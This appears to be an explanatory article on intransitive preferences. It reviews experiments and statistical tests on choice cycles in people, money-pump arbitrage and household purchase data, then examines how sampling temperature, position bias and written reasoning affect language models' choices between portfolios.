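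Tversky expected only some people to follow it. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant picked it most of the time. He found cycles by that standard, which violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

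In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. The usual test measures how much worse the data fit when the hypothesis is imposed, and compares the difference with a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution is wrong for WST, which only sets limits on the choice probabilities. When the data fall outside the limits, the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy WST lie on the boundary, and the size of a chance violation depends on the shape of the boundary there. With the correct distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found that researchers had cited Tversky more than 600 times in the previous 20 years and the correction fewer than 25 times.

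### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, which every mixture of rankings satisfies. Six of the eight participants had choice proportions outside its limits, but only one was significantly outside at the 5% level, and another was borderline. The number of broken limits was a poor guide to significance. One participant broke six of the 20 limits, all by small amounts, and a mixture of rankings would produce a deviation that large about a third of the time.

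They add that if the ten volunteers Tversky screened out had shown no significant violations, the total would be one volunteer in 18, about what chance alone would produce. That is a fair warning about selected samples, but Tversky claimed only that some people have cycles, and a low rate across all volunteers doesn't refute that.

Their own experiment avoided the selection problem by recruiting 18 students at the University of Illinois without screening them. The students were given three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to 2007 prices. In another, every gamble had the same average payout of $8.80, which made the choices harder. The prizes in the last set were gift certificates for things such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each set, and the experimenters played out one of those choices for real.

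This produced 54 sets of data, one for each student and set of gambles. Only two violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. Up to about three false positives would be expected from 54 tests at the 5% level. The proportions stayed within the limits in 36 of the data sets, according to the individual results, although the number given in the article's text is 23.

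The same data show that simply counting cycles can be misleading. Five gambles contain ten triples, so 20 rounds of answers contain 200. A student who tossed a coin every time would average 50 cyclic triples. The student with the two significant violations had 29 and 46, while several students whose data fit a mixture of rankings had about 50, perhaps because they were close to indifferent. The 29 cyclic triples were stronger evidence because the same preferences kept recurring.

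Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, and found four significant violations of the mixture model. This is little evidence about individuals, because pooling can both create and hide cycles. Their check of whether the test can find real violations is more useful. They drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the model's limits, simulated 20 answers per pair, and rejected the model in 77% of cases. The test therefore usually detects choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, though it cannot detect a cyclic preference whose choice probabilities fall inside the limits.

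### Birnbaum's objection

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows how easily that can happen. Suppose someone answers three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the three opposite choices. Every round is a cycle. But over all 100 rounds, the three proportions (A over B, B over C and C over A) are 66% each. They add up to 1.98, just inside the triangle inequality's upper limit of 2. They are also almost the same as those of the student who always picked the nearest meeting place, whose answers on any single day were consistent.

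A person who switches between the two opposite cycles passes the test as long as neither takes up more than two thirds of the rounds. To distinguish this person from the student, an experimenter has to look at which answers occur together. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would allow this.

Birnbaum also objects to the assumption that a person's answers are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues had separated related questions with other gambles so that each answer would be a fresh draw from the person's mixture of rankings. If this had worked, a student's answers in the first round would have been as similar to those in the twentieth as to those in the second. Birnbaum found in their data that, for 15 of the 18 students, agreement fell as the rounds got further apart. If distance made no difference, at least 15 students would show such a decline only about 0.4% of the time.

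In another experiment, which he ran with Jeffrey Bahra, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds of 20 choices and later followed the reverse ranking just as perfectly. Someone who drew a new ranking for every question would almost never do that. A chooser whose rankings last a long time pays a bookie only a few fees before refusing to trade.

### The true-and-error model

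Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences throughout a round of questions and makes independent errors when answering. The model allows these preferences to be cyclic and to differ between people, or between rounds for the same person.

The experimenter asks every question twice in each round, with other questions in between. A person with an error rate of e changes their answer with probability 2e(1 − e), so the experimenter can estimate e from the share of changed answers.

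Birnbaum reanalyses a study in which 327 people chose twice between a safer and a riskier gamble. Of these, 181 picked the safer gamble both times, 75 picked the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The switches imply an error rate, e, of about 12%. Someone who prefers the safer gamble will pick it twice with probability (1 − e)², and someone who prefers the riskier one will pick the safer one twice by mistake with probability e². The model fits best if 72% of people truly preferred the safer gamble. It then predicts that about 74 people would pick the riskier gamble twice, close to the 75 observed.

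If the two answers had been independent, only about 37 people would have picked the riskier gamble twice. This is weaker evidence against the mixture model than it seems, because the comparison pools answers from different people. Stable differences in taste would make a person's two answers agree even if that person chose independently each time. The decline in agreement within individual students is better evidence against independence.

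To test transitivity, the experimenter applies the same reasoning to three questions. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the error rates on these questions are e₁, e₂ and e₃. If the person truly ranks A, B, C, they made an error only on the last question, which has probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃. Someone whose true preferences are cyclic in this way gives the same answers by making no errors, with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃). Similar terms cover the other six possible sets of true preferences. The experimenter then weights each term by how common that set of preferences is and adds them up to predict how often the cycle will appear.

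The experimenter estimates the weights and error rates that best fit all eight possible patterns of answers. They then repeat the fit without the two cyclic preferences. If the fit becomes much worse, transitive rankings plus errors can't explain the data.

Birnbaum illustrates this with invented data from 200 rounds, of which 71 show the same cycle. The choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequality, so a test based on proportions would accept a mixture of rankings. But if the answers were independent, those proportions would produce only about 55 such cycles. A true-and-error model predicts 71 if it has a cyclic preference in 66% of rounds, the ranking A, C, B in the rest, and error rates of about 20%. The best version without cyclic preferences predicts 49.

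Studies that applied the method to real data have mostly found transitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of their participants had a truly cyclic preference in the triple they examined. Among the 183 people who answered most reliably, 77% followed the same ranking and 9% followed its reverse. So Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for Tversky's kind of cycle is weak, even though he rejects their method.

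Birnbaum does point out one exception in their experiment, which he says may or may not be real. One student picked A over B 90% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80%, and D over A 80%, using the letters in the table above. This is the kind of cycle Tversky predicted, and all four choices appeared together in 12 of the 20 rounds. A chooser who draws a new ranking for every question would show that pattern in at most 32% of rounds, and would have only a 0.8% chance of showing it in 12 or more. But the experiment had 18 students and five possible sets of four gambles, so a result this unusual could easily appear somewhere by chance.

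In a reply in the same journal, Regenwetter and his co-authors argued that counting patterns has problems of its own. Five options allow 1,024 patterns of answers, so 20 rounds leave most of them unobserved. With three options, a pattern test needs less data but is less demanding. Pattern tests also depend on grouping the answers correctly. If a preference changes halfway through what the experimenter treats as one round, that round combines answers from two states, and a cyclic preference can look transitive. The test still assumes that the rounds are independent.

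The reply is right that pattern tests need a lot of data, but some people with cyclic preferences still pass a test based on proportions. Asking about fewer options many more times would help, as long as participants don't start to remember their answers.

### What choices alone can't settle

Even unlimited data on patterns of answers would not always show whether someone has a cyclic preference. Suppose a person has a single cyclic preference and errs on each question independently, a third of the time. They pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. A chooser who draws one of Condorcet's three rankings afresh for every question has the same probabilities and also answers independently. Each pattern of answers is therefore as likely from one chooser as from the other.

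The problem gets worse if errors can be more common than correct answers. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives an example in which a chooser has fixed utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three options, but the errors in comparing the best and worst are so lopsided that the chooser picks the worst two thirds of the time. The example means that choice proportions alone can't refute every theory that combines a transitive ranking with errors, though it isn't a plausible description of most decisions.

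This limits what researchers can conclude from several studies that report cycles. Butler and Pogrebna tested people on lotteries built like the three investment portfolios, where someone who always picks the lottery more likely to win each two-way contest will choose in a cycle. They checked both WST and the triangle inequality and concluded that some preferences were cyclic. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum later argued that changing rankings combined with errors could explain the same choices. That combination can violate both conditions at once, as the earlier example of two people with different rankings showed.

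In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) develop a model to explain how people could arrive at cyclic preferences. In the model, people compare gambles one feature at a time, then weigh the advantage in prize against the advantage in probability. Cycles can arise if large differences count for disproportionately more on one feature than on the other. Suppose each step in prize between Tversky's gambles counts for one point, while a difference of n steps in probability counts for n²/2 points. Between neighbours, the larger prize wins by 1 point to 0.5. Between A and E, the higher probability wins by 8 points to 4. This person therefore has Tversky's cycle, even though they give every difference some weight.

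The model fits most individuals well in six replications of Tversky's experiment, and many of these people violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST) as the model predicts. The good fit makes cyclic preferences more believable because the model provides a mechanism for them. But a transitive model with more complicated errors may fit equally well.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to exclude all such models by using response times. They rely on the well-established psychological finding that people answer faster when they find a choice easier. People usually choose the worse option by mistake when the two options are close, so these mistakes should tend to be slow.

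In their framework, every answer comes from a momentary leaning, which is the person's underlying preference plus an error. A positive leaning favours X, a negative one favours Y, and the further it is from zero, the faster the answer. The errors can follow any distribution and can differ between pairs, as long as they average zero.

The researchers then look at every possible deadline and ask which option the person had picked more often by that time. If X is never behind at any deadline and is ahead at some, they conclude that the person truly prefers X. In symbols, let G(X,t) be the share of the person's X choices that took no longer than t, and let G(Y,t) be the same share for Y. The condition is:

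p(X,Y) × G(X,t) ≥ p(Y,X) × G(Y,t)

This has to hold at every deadline t.

Picking X before a deadline means the leaning was above some level z, and picking Y by then means it was below −z. If X has been picked at least as often as Y by every deadline, then for every z, a leaning above z is at least as likely as one below −z. The average leaning is therefore zero or positive, and it equals the underlying preference because the errors average zero.

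The portfolio chooser shows how the method avoids inferring a false preference. Portfolio A usually feels slightly better than B, by 4 to 3, but sometimes feels much worse, by 1 to 3. This chooser picks A two thirds of the time, but chooses B faster because the difference is larger when B feels better. B is therefore ahead at early deadlines, so the method doesn't conclude that the person prefers A. The same is true of the other two pairs. This is correct because the three portfolios are equally good on average.

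Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The method identified a preference for 57% of choices in the first experiment and 77% in the second. Where it had identified every preference around a possible cycle of gambles, the preferences formed a cycle in an average of 19% of cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first and from zero to half in the second.

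They conclude that no transitive model with noise can explain these cycles. In theory, this holds for any such model that fits their assumptions about errors and response times. But the theorem applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, and the experiments only estimate these from a limited number of answers.

One person classified as cyclic picked a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 13 of 20 trials, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 18, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 12. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. The response times add some evidence, but they come from the same 20 answers. Simulating noisy people with transitive preferences and applying the method to the same number of answers would show how often it finds cycles by mistake.

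Even without that problem, the method leaves most apparent cycles unexplained. It confirmed 19% of WST violations as truly cyclic in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be due to noise or to cyclic preferences.

The cycles it found most often also differ from Tversky's. People accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, then gave up a large chance of winning for a much larger prize. Tversky had predicted the opposite, that people would choose the larger prize when the differences were small and the better chance of winning when they were large. If both kinds of cycle are real, overlooking small differences in probability can't explain them all.

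### A test made to measure

Researchers may find few cycles partly because they give everyone the same gambles. Someone's preferences might cycle only for particular amounts of money. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) therefore designed gambles for each participant in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*.

They began by finding six amounts of money, starting at €20, that were equally spaced in value for that person. Call them 0 to 5. They then built sets of three gambles whose payouts depended on the same random event. In one set, each of three outcomes was equally likely:

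| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three gambles have the same total value. But compared with B, A is two steps better in one outcome and one step worse in each of the other two. B has the same kind of advantage over C, and C has it over A. According to regret theory, people give extra weight to large differences because they expect to regret missing out on a much better result. Someone who does this should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

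Baillon and colleagues tested 14 such sets on students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 50. They also measured how much extra weight each student gave to large differences, and 35 of the 50 weighted them in the way that should produce this cycle. In computer simulations of people who follow regret theory, at least 25% of answers were cyclic even with very large errors, and in more realistic cases about half were. The students' answers were cyclic only 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the set, and the predicted cycle was no more common than its reverse.

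Errors alone could explain that many cycles. When the experimenters repeated some of these questions, the students changed 27% of their answers. If every question has the same error rate e, a person with a transitive ranking produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is half the probability of changing an answer. With 27% of answers changed, errors alone would therefore make 13.5% of sets cyclic. The observed average across the 14 sets was 10.4%.

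This is strong evidence against regret theory as an explanation of choices between such gambles, but weaker evidence against cyclic preferences in general. Baillon and colleagues note that their main model doesn't cover rules like Tversky's, in which people consider one feature at a time and may stop before reaching the others. They also tested a different theory, based on how similar the options seem, and found some support for its prediction that certain people would cycle more often than others.

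The way options are displayed may explain part of the disagreement. The abstract of *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one a preregistered replication, that found violations of transitivity using the statistical approach of Regenwetter and colleagues. People's preferences were much more likely to be transitive when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. This fits the idea that cycles come from comparing options feature by feature. It also suggests that a bookie could make cycles more common by choosing how to display the goods, and that a buyer could avoid many of them by valuing each item separately.

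### Trading against people's answers

None of these experiments charged participants for swapping one gamble for another. The student who may have had Tversky's cycle would have been a promising target for a money pump, since that student's choice proportions suggest that a loop of four free swaps would take about five offers. But someone who prefers D to A when both are free may not prefer it enough to pay even a few cents for the swap.

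Economists have tested this more directly with preference reversals. In a typical experiment, people choose between a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer gamble but state a higher price for the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the riskier gamble at $6 and the safer one at $4, but would rather have the safer one. A trader can sell them the riskier gamble for $6, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The person then has $2 less and neither gamble.

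This isn't necessarily a cycle in the person's choices. They may just state too high a price for the riskier gamble, and would take $6 in cash over it if offered the choice. The difference doesn't matter to the trader, as long as the person has to trade at the prices they stated.

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien carried out such trades in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985). The threat of losing money did not eliminate the reversals, but it narrowed the gap between the stated prices and so reduced the amount a trader could take each time. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded repeatedly with the same people. After about three rounds, most participants had changed their answers so that the trades no longer made money.

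If the person in the example lost $2 a round and stopped after three rounds, the trader would make $6, whereas the loop in the money-pump argument never ends. The scheme would still be worthwhile if new customers were easy to find, because each would have to learn the same lesson. Laboratory trades also make the loss unusually obvious because all the steps happen within minutes, while someone who made the same three trades months apart might never notice it.

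### The money pump index

The largest estimates of what inconsistency might cost come from the grocery records that Echenique and colleagues studied. Their money pump index is the profit an arbitrager could make, as a share of what the household spent on the inconsistent purchases.

Suppose coffee costs $5 a packet and tea costs $4 in January, and a household buys six packets of coffee and four of tea for $46. In February the prices swap, and the household buys four packets of coffee and six of tea, again for $46. The February basket would have cost only $44 in January, so the household showed that it preferred the January basket by paying more for it. But the January basket would have cost only $44 in February, so the February purchase shows the opposite preference.

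An arbitrager who bought each basket in the month it was cheaper, and sold it to the household in the month the household bought it, would make $2 on each basket, or $4 in total. The household spent $92, so the index is 4/92, or about 4.3%.

A longer cycle works in the same way. Let xₖ be the basket that the household bought in period k and pₖ the prices in that period. For a cycle of n periods, the index is:

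MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

Here pₖ·xₖ is the cost of period k's basket at that period's prices, and the first basket follows the last. Each term in the top line is the amount the household could have saved by buying the next basket in the cycle instead.

Echenique and colleagues found many inconsistencies in several hundred households' food purchases, but they could not distinguish the typical index of about 6% from the effect of measurement error. In the example, if the household had really bought five packets each of coffee and tea in both months, there would be no inconsistency. Misrecording just one packet of coffee as tea in one month, and one packet of tea as coffee in the other, would produce the 4.3%.

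Mistakes by the shopper would have the same effect as mistakes in the records. The index is never negative for an inconsistent set of purchases, so the errors can't cancel out in an average over such sets. A household with fixed tastes and some noise will therefore have a positive average, so we can't treat the 6% as the cost of cyclic preferences alone. A low index also doesn't prove that a household is consistent. If prices hardly change from month to month, even very inconsistent purchases will produce only small savings.

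It is also unclear which cycle to measure, since one household's purchases over ten shopping periods can contain up to 1,112,073 different cycles, and the number grows rapidly with each further period. Echenique and colleagues averaged over short cycles. In a 2013 comment on their article, Bart Smeulders and three co-authors proved that calculating the average or median over all cycles is computationally intractable in general. They proposed using the largest and smallest index of any cycle instead, which a computer can find quickly.

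The largest index is closer to what a well-informed bookie would want to know, since he would choose the most profitable cycle, not an average one. But it is also the index that noise inflates most, because when small errors produce many cycles, the largest tends to be one in which several errors happened to add up.

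## Sampling temperature as a noise scale in language models

Whoever runs a language model can set the size of one kind of error directly by choosing the sampling temperature, whereas experimenters studying people have to infer the size of the errors from repeated answers. If the model answers with a single token, this error follows the logit formula exactly.

### From scores to a choice

Suppose a prompt describes two options, labelled A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each score by the temperature T, takes the exponential of each result, and rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. It then samples the reply using these numbers as probabilities. Programmers call this rule softmax. For the two labels alone, it gives:

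p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zA − zB)/T))

Here zA and zB are the two scores, and zA − zB is the logit gap. This is the logit formula again, with scores in place of utilities and T in place of the noise scale.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that the same probabilities arise if the software adds a random error to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Each error must be T times an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right.

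They prove this with an integral, but a proof using alarm clocks is quicker. If ε is a standard Gumbel error, exp(−ε) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, on average once per minute. The token with the highest z + Tε is also the one with the lowest exp(−ε)/exp(z/T). Dividing a waiting time by exp(z/T) makes the alarm ring exp(z/T) times as often, so the chosen token is the one whose alarm rings first. An alarm that rings twice as often as another is twice as likely to ring first. Each token's chance of being chosen is therefore its rate, exp(z/T), divided by the sum of the rates for all tokens, which is the softmax rule.

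This result applies to one question at a time. The model computes new scores for every question, so the softmax rule doesn't force its answers to different questions to be consistent with each other. A model could favour A over B, B over C and C over A, with Gumbel error around each preference. Buchanan and Foster note that the scores within a single menu always form a ranking, so only separate menus can test transitivity.

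### Twelve models choosing portfolios

They ran such a test on twelve models available in June 2026. Seven had publicly released weights and came from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. In each question, the model had to choose between investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, and answer with one letter.

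The temperature was 1 throughout. For the seven public models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly, which avoided sampling error. For most of the proprietary models, they had to estimate probabilities by repeating questions, asking each comparison in the transitivity test 25 times.

To correct for position bias, Buchanan and Foster asked most questions in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps, which cancels any constant bonus for the first option. They ran six tests of consistency, each with a top score of 1:

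| Test | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reply is one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be picked | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
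| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding an option worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

On transitivity, eleven models scored at least 0.957 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The test counts only sets of three options in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, so a model that chose at random would score 0.5. Because the test uses only the direction of each preference, the public models would get the same scores at any temperature. Haiku's score comes from sampled answers, and sampling error could have reversed some close comparisons. Prompt wording also had a small effect, with the public models' scores ranging from 0.89 to 1.00 across three versions.

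The models did much worse when the order of the options changed or an irrelevant option appeared. Given two identical portfolios, Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 on reflexivity, which implies an average logit gap of more than 7 between options that differed only in label and position.

The reflexivity and independence scores, however, are hard to compare across models because both depend on noise. Each score is 2/(1 + exp(x/T)), where x is the size of the unwanted gap or shift and T is the temperature. Raising T would improve the score without reducing the bias. A model whose scores barely respond to the portfolios has the same advantage.

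Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function to each model. It equals the expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, with returns in percentage points. They also estimated κ, the number of logits per unit of this utility. Gemma 4 has a κ of 1.48 and the worst independence score, 0.12, while Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.039 and the best score, 0.92. Converting the average scores back into logits and dividing by κ suggests that the irrelevant option shifted Gemma's preferences by about 1.8 units of utility and Llama's by about 4.2. This conversion is rough, but it reverses the order of the two models, so Llama probably owes its better score to noise.

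All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Such differences can change decisions. For example, Qwen 3 14B's estimated utility is higher for a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation than for one with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 8B's is higher for the second, safer portfolio.

Buchanan and Foster also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have specific levels of risk aversion. They measured β at 0.000087 and 0.00456, against targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the measured value, although they describe both as lying within the 95% confidence intervals. The results are close enough for most purposes. Training also raised κ from 0.039 to 1.00 in one version and 0.72 in the other, so at the same temperature the trained models were roughly 20 to 25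 times less noisy relative to their preferences.

### What a change of temperature does to choices

If the scores stay the same, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to 1/T. A model that picks A over B 60% of the time at T = 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds are 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, and the model picks A 69% of the time. At T = 2 the odds are the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22 to 1, and the model picks A 55% of the time.

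Changing the sampling temperature can't change whether a model satisfies weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity, as long as the temperature stays above zero. Those conditions depend only on which probabilities are at least 50% and which are larger than others. At any temperature above zero, a probability of 50% stays at 50% and a larger probability stays larger.

The number of cycles in the answers changes with temperature. The table compares two models. One ranks A one logit above B and B one logit above C. The other has cyclic preferences, and at T = 1 it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

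| Temperature | Transitive model: chance of a cycle | Cyclic model: chance of a cycle | Cyclic model: sum of the three probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.8% | 27.2% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 12.7% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 52.0% | 2.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 91.2% | 2.91 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

At T = 2 the two models are hard to tell apart by counting cycles. At T = 0.5 the difference is obvious.

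Temperature can also change the result of the triangle inequality test, as the last column shows. At T = 1 the cyclic model's sum is exactly at the limit of 2, but at T = 0.5 each probability is 80% and the sum is 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Raising the temperature can hide a failure. Probabilities of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 70% for A over C break the inequality, with a sum of 2.1. At T = 2 they become 75%, 75% and 60%, and the sum falls to 1.9. Any model will pass at a high enough temperature, because every probability gets close to 50%. Researchers should therefore report the temperature with the test result.

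At T = 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. A model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A only 51% of the time each at T = 1 will therefore make all three choices every time at T = 0. In effect, one answer at T = 0 gives the majority answer from an unlimited number of samples at T = 1, provided the model's scores are reproducible.

### Temperature in dollars

A researcher can convert temperature into money by adding a charge to one option and measuring how far the logit gap moves. If each dollar moves the gap by 0.5, the noise scale is T/0.5, or $2 at T = 1 and 40 cents at T = 0.2. A bookie can earn at most 0.28 times the noise scale per offer from a transitive chooser, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 cuts this maximum from about 56 cents to 11 cents.

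The next table adds a model with cyclic preferences that values each new item $1 more than the one it holds. As before, the bookie has no costs and charges each model the most profitable price.

| Temperature | Noise scale | Transitive model | Cyclic model with $1 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 | $1.11 | $1.35 |
| 1 | $2 | 56 cents | 81 cents |
| 0.5 | $1 | 28 cents | 57 cents |
| 0.2 | 40 cents | 11 cents | 51 cents |
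| 0.1 | 20 cents | 6 cents | 59 cents |
| 0.05 | 10 cents | 3 cents | 70 cents |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | just under $1 |

As the temperature falls, the bookie's income from the transitive model falls steadily to zero, while the income from the cyclic model falls to a minimum of 50 cents at T = 0.25 and then rises. Lowering the temperature reduces the bookie's income by making large random errors rarer, but it also makes the cyclic model accept fees under $1 more reliably, and below T = 0.25 this second effect is larger. Lowering the temperature to protect a model from a bookie may therefore increase the model's losses if it has a strong cycle.

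In a weak cycle, where the model chooses the preferred item in each pair only 51% of the time at T = 1, the logit gap is 0.04, worth 8 cents in this example. At T = 0 the model completes the loop every time, but the bookie can charge no more than 8 cents a swap. At T = 1 the bookie could earn about 57 cents an offer from the same model, nearly all of it from noise.

The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of noise in different models. One unit of Buchanan and Foster's utility is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. At T = 1, the noise scale is about 0.7 units for Gemma 4 and 26 units for Llama 3.1 8B. If one portfolio is better than another by ten units, Gemma will pick it practically every time and Llama about 60% of the time, so testing both models at T = 1 doesn't compare them at the same noise level.

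### When the software drops unlikely tokens

The 1/T rule assumes that the software samples from the whole vocabulary. Many systems instead use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that would otherwise pick A 92% of the time always picks A. Buchanan and Foster turned top-p sampling off. At that threshold, it wouldn't stop a bookie who charges a transitive chooser the best price, because the chooser refuses that offer only 78% of the time, which is below the threshold, and so would still sometimes accept. But it would remove rarer and more expensive mistakes.

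High temperatures cause a different problem. They spread probability over the whole vocabulary, so the model more often replies with something other than A or B. Even at T = 1, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. If the experimenter discards those replies, the odds between A and B still follow the rule.

### Position bias

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove a preference for the first option. Buchanan and Foster argue that this position bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But position also affected choices between different portfolios. They compared each public model's answers to the same question with the portfolios in both orders. The model picked the same position both times in 14% of cases when one portfolio offered a higher return at higher risk, in 42% when the two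 were about equally good, and never when one was clearly better.

A bookie who controls the order of the options can exploit a model's bias toward the first one. In the main set of questions, Qwen 3 14B gave the first option an average bonus of 1.38 logits. If a dollar is worth 0.5 logits to a model with this bonus, listing an offer first affects the model's choice as much as cutting the price by $2.76. At T = 1 the bookie could earn at most $1.43 per offer on average from such a model, even if its underlying preferences are transitive. At T = 0 the model would accept every swap at just under $2.76 more than the swap is worth to it.

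The order-corrected logit gaps don't reveal this risk, because they average over both orders and the bookie needs only one. A user could reduce the risk by asking the model about each offer in both orders and accepting only if both answers are yes.

### Answers after written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the software applies the temperature to every token. The reasoning may make one answer almost certain before the model writes the final letter. The choice probability is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written, and it no longer follows the 1/T rule.

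For example, suppose a model at T = 1 starts its reasoning with "return" 40% of the time, "risk" 30% of the time and "fees" 30% of the time. If it starts with "return", it always chooses B, and otherwise it chooses A. It therefore picks A 60% of the time at T = 1. The 1/T rule predicts that this will rise to 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2. But a lower temperature favours the most likely opening, "return", so the model actually picks A 53% of the time at T = 0.5 and 32% at T = 0.2. At T = 0 it always picks B.

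The majority preference has reversed, which can't happen with one-token answers. If it reverses for one pair of options but not for others, a change of temperature can create or remove a majority cycle. The limit of 0.28 times the noise scale no longer applies either, because an error about the price in the model's reasoning could lead it to accept a terrible offer, much like a lapse.

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, and the size of the estimated bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. The models' preferences also became stronger in logits, but the bias grew after adjusting for that too. The result may not apply to models trained to reason at length, since these models were only instructed to reason.

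Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that if the temperature T is unknown, sampled choices reveal only the ratio of κ to T. For one-token answers, a bookie needs only that ratio, because it determines the noise scale in money. When the model reasons before answering, a researcher has to measure directly how often it accepts offers at different prices, including very bad offers.

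### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt at T = 0, although in theory the answer should never change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 225 scenarios about cultural values, each with two possible answers, and repeated every scenario at least 30 times at T = 0. Six models never changed an answer. Median agreement between repeats was about 99.5%, and the lowest was 91.7%, for Sonar Pro.

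Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at T = 0. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. When the lab used software that keeps the rounding the same for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

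If the model answers with one token, rounding differences should reverse only choices that are almost exactly tied. A bookie would earn almost nothing from such errors, because even a small overcharge would break the tie. But if the model reasons first, rounding could change a nearly tied word early in the text and lead the model to a different conclusion, and that mistake could be expensive.

### What the temperature sweeps found

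Three studies from 2026 varied the temperature and found that rankings changed little. Didenko and colleagues retested eleven of their models at the vendors' recommended temperatures. The models kept much the same order on both of the test's value scales, with far more agreement than chance would produce.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Across six temperatures from 0 to 1, only 8 of 150 comparisons showed a significant change in preferences, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Changing the task, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, produced significant changes in 22 of 60 comparisons.

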